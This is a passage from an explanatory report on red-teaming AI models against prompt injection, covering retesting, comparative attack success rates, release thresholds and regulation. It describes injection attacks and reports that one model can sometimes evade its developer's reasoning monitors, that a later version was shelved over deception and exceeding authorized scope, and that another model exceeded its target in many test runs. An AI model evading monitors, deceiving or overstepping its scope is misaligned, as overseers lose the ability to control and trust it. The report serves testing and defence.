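They then repeat the full attack with new layouts, a spoken version and a picture designed to persuade the user to approve. They also check that the assistant still forwards messages when the user asks it to. If none of 300 independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate for those attacks is probably below 1%. If any succeed, the finding stays open until the owner improves the repair or an authorized manager accepts the remaining risk in writing.

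After fixing a weakness, the developer keeps the attack as a permanent test. The developer runs it on every new version of the model and after changes to the system prompt, the image software or the tools, because any of these could reopen the weakness. Shi and colleagues describe a set of attacks that Google runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google also catalogues new attacks that its own testers and outside programmes find on its Workspace office software. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked.

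Permanent tests become less informative as models improve. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used tests of known attacks through connectors, search and function calls. It has since retired them because recent models score almost perfectly. A developer could still run such tests privately as an inexpensive way to detect when a new version gets worse.

### Results for the newest models

Developers have published prompt-injection results for the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but the tests differ. Several results combine scores for computer use, coding and text tools, which can hide a weakness in one of them.

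| Model | Setting | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, tools and computer use combined | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use only, no safeguards | Attempts | 0.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser only, no safeguards | Attacks | 3.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use combined | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
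| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect injections | Attempts | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Web pages, code and emails | Not specified | 0.7% |

The table includes Opus 5 because Anthropic's summary of its tests of Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, compares the two models only in words. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test Anthropic reports, but Anthropic warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. A company that upgrades from Opus 5 should therefore rerun its own attacks.

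Opus 5 may well be more resistant than Astra, but their 15-attempt results, 2.0% and 8.5%, don't show by how much. Both tests drew on Gray Swan's collections of attacks, but Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI 1,810. Both companies also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows a rough check. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage that puts attackers' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison. The rate was 27.0% in OpenAI's, so OpenAI's test was evidently harder for that model. OpenAI also ran Astra with safeguards enabled.

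Astra's improvement over Sol also depends on the test. In OpenAI's own test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of Sol's rate. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, slightly less than a third. OpenAI continued to train Astra against automated attackers like those in its own test, so Gray Swan's result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

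OpenAI also ran a test that resembles a prompt injection during browser use. While doing a browsing task, agents came across a simulated message board whose posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate would be lower in ordinary use.

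The figure for Gemini 4 Argon comes from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, which doesn't give the number of attempts or distinguish web pages from email. Mowshowitz calls the model's resistance to injections "world class" after reading Google's safety report, but complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant. The table has no separate figure for instructions carried by images, so a developer whose product reads screenshots or photographs will have to measure that risk.

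### Deciding whether to release

A developer should set its release thresholds before it sees the results, for the same reason that testers define success beforehand. The thresholds should depend on what an attack could do. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people use an assistant and one in 10,000 of them receives a well-designed attack each day, for a total of 100 attacks a day. A success rate of 2% would produce two victims a day, and a rate of 0.2% would produce one every five days. Either rate might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a misleading summary, but even the lower rate would be unacceptable if a successful attack emptied the victim's bank account.

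One of the best-known thresholds is the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. It measures how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, so a product team still needs its own limit for injections. According to OpenAI, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra reached this level, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

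Google also has thresholds for red team results. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon states that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure Mowshowitz. Outsiders can't judge such a statement without knowing the thresholds and the results.

Whoever approves the release also needs a description of the remaining risk. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. This matters because OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs of harm after release. Customers who know about this weakness can add checks that examine only the agent's actions.

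Releasing a product to a few users first can limit the damage from weaknesses its developers missed. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* describes how Google began with trusted security specialists, took part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access, and used early feedback to refine its safeguards. Google widened access after about two weeks. It was mainly concerned that criminals would misuse the model's hacking ability, but a phased release also limits the damage from injections if the first users report strange behaviour and the developer can withdraw the product quickly.

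A trial run without real effects puts even fewer people at risk. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff and had software flag harmful behaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI cautions that its staff's work differs from its customers'. In the trading example, the bank could feed live news to the application for a month and record its recommendations without placing any orders. A month without problems would show that the application handles ordinary news, but it would show little about how it handles attacks, because there may have been none. The red team should add false stories to the trial's private copy of the feed to test this.

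Internal tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, linked the decision to internal safety tests. The reported failures involved deception and exceeding authorized scope, not multimodal attacks. OpenAI had reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in one test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A good result for one version evidently doesn't guarantee that the next will behave well, which is a strong reason to repeat the tests for each version.

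The law leaves most of these decisions to developers. The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing only from providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As part of evaluating their models, these providers must carry out and document adversarial tests to find and reduce systemic risks. A separate duty, not yet in effect, will require providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to make their systems resistant to attacks, including manipulated inputs, but the Act doesn't prescribe red teaming for them. A company that builds an email assistant on another company's model will usually have neither duty, even though its choice of permissions may determine how much harm an injected instruction can do.
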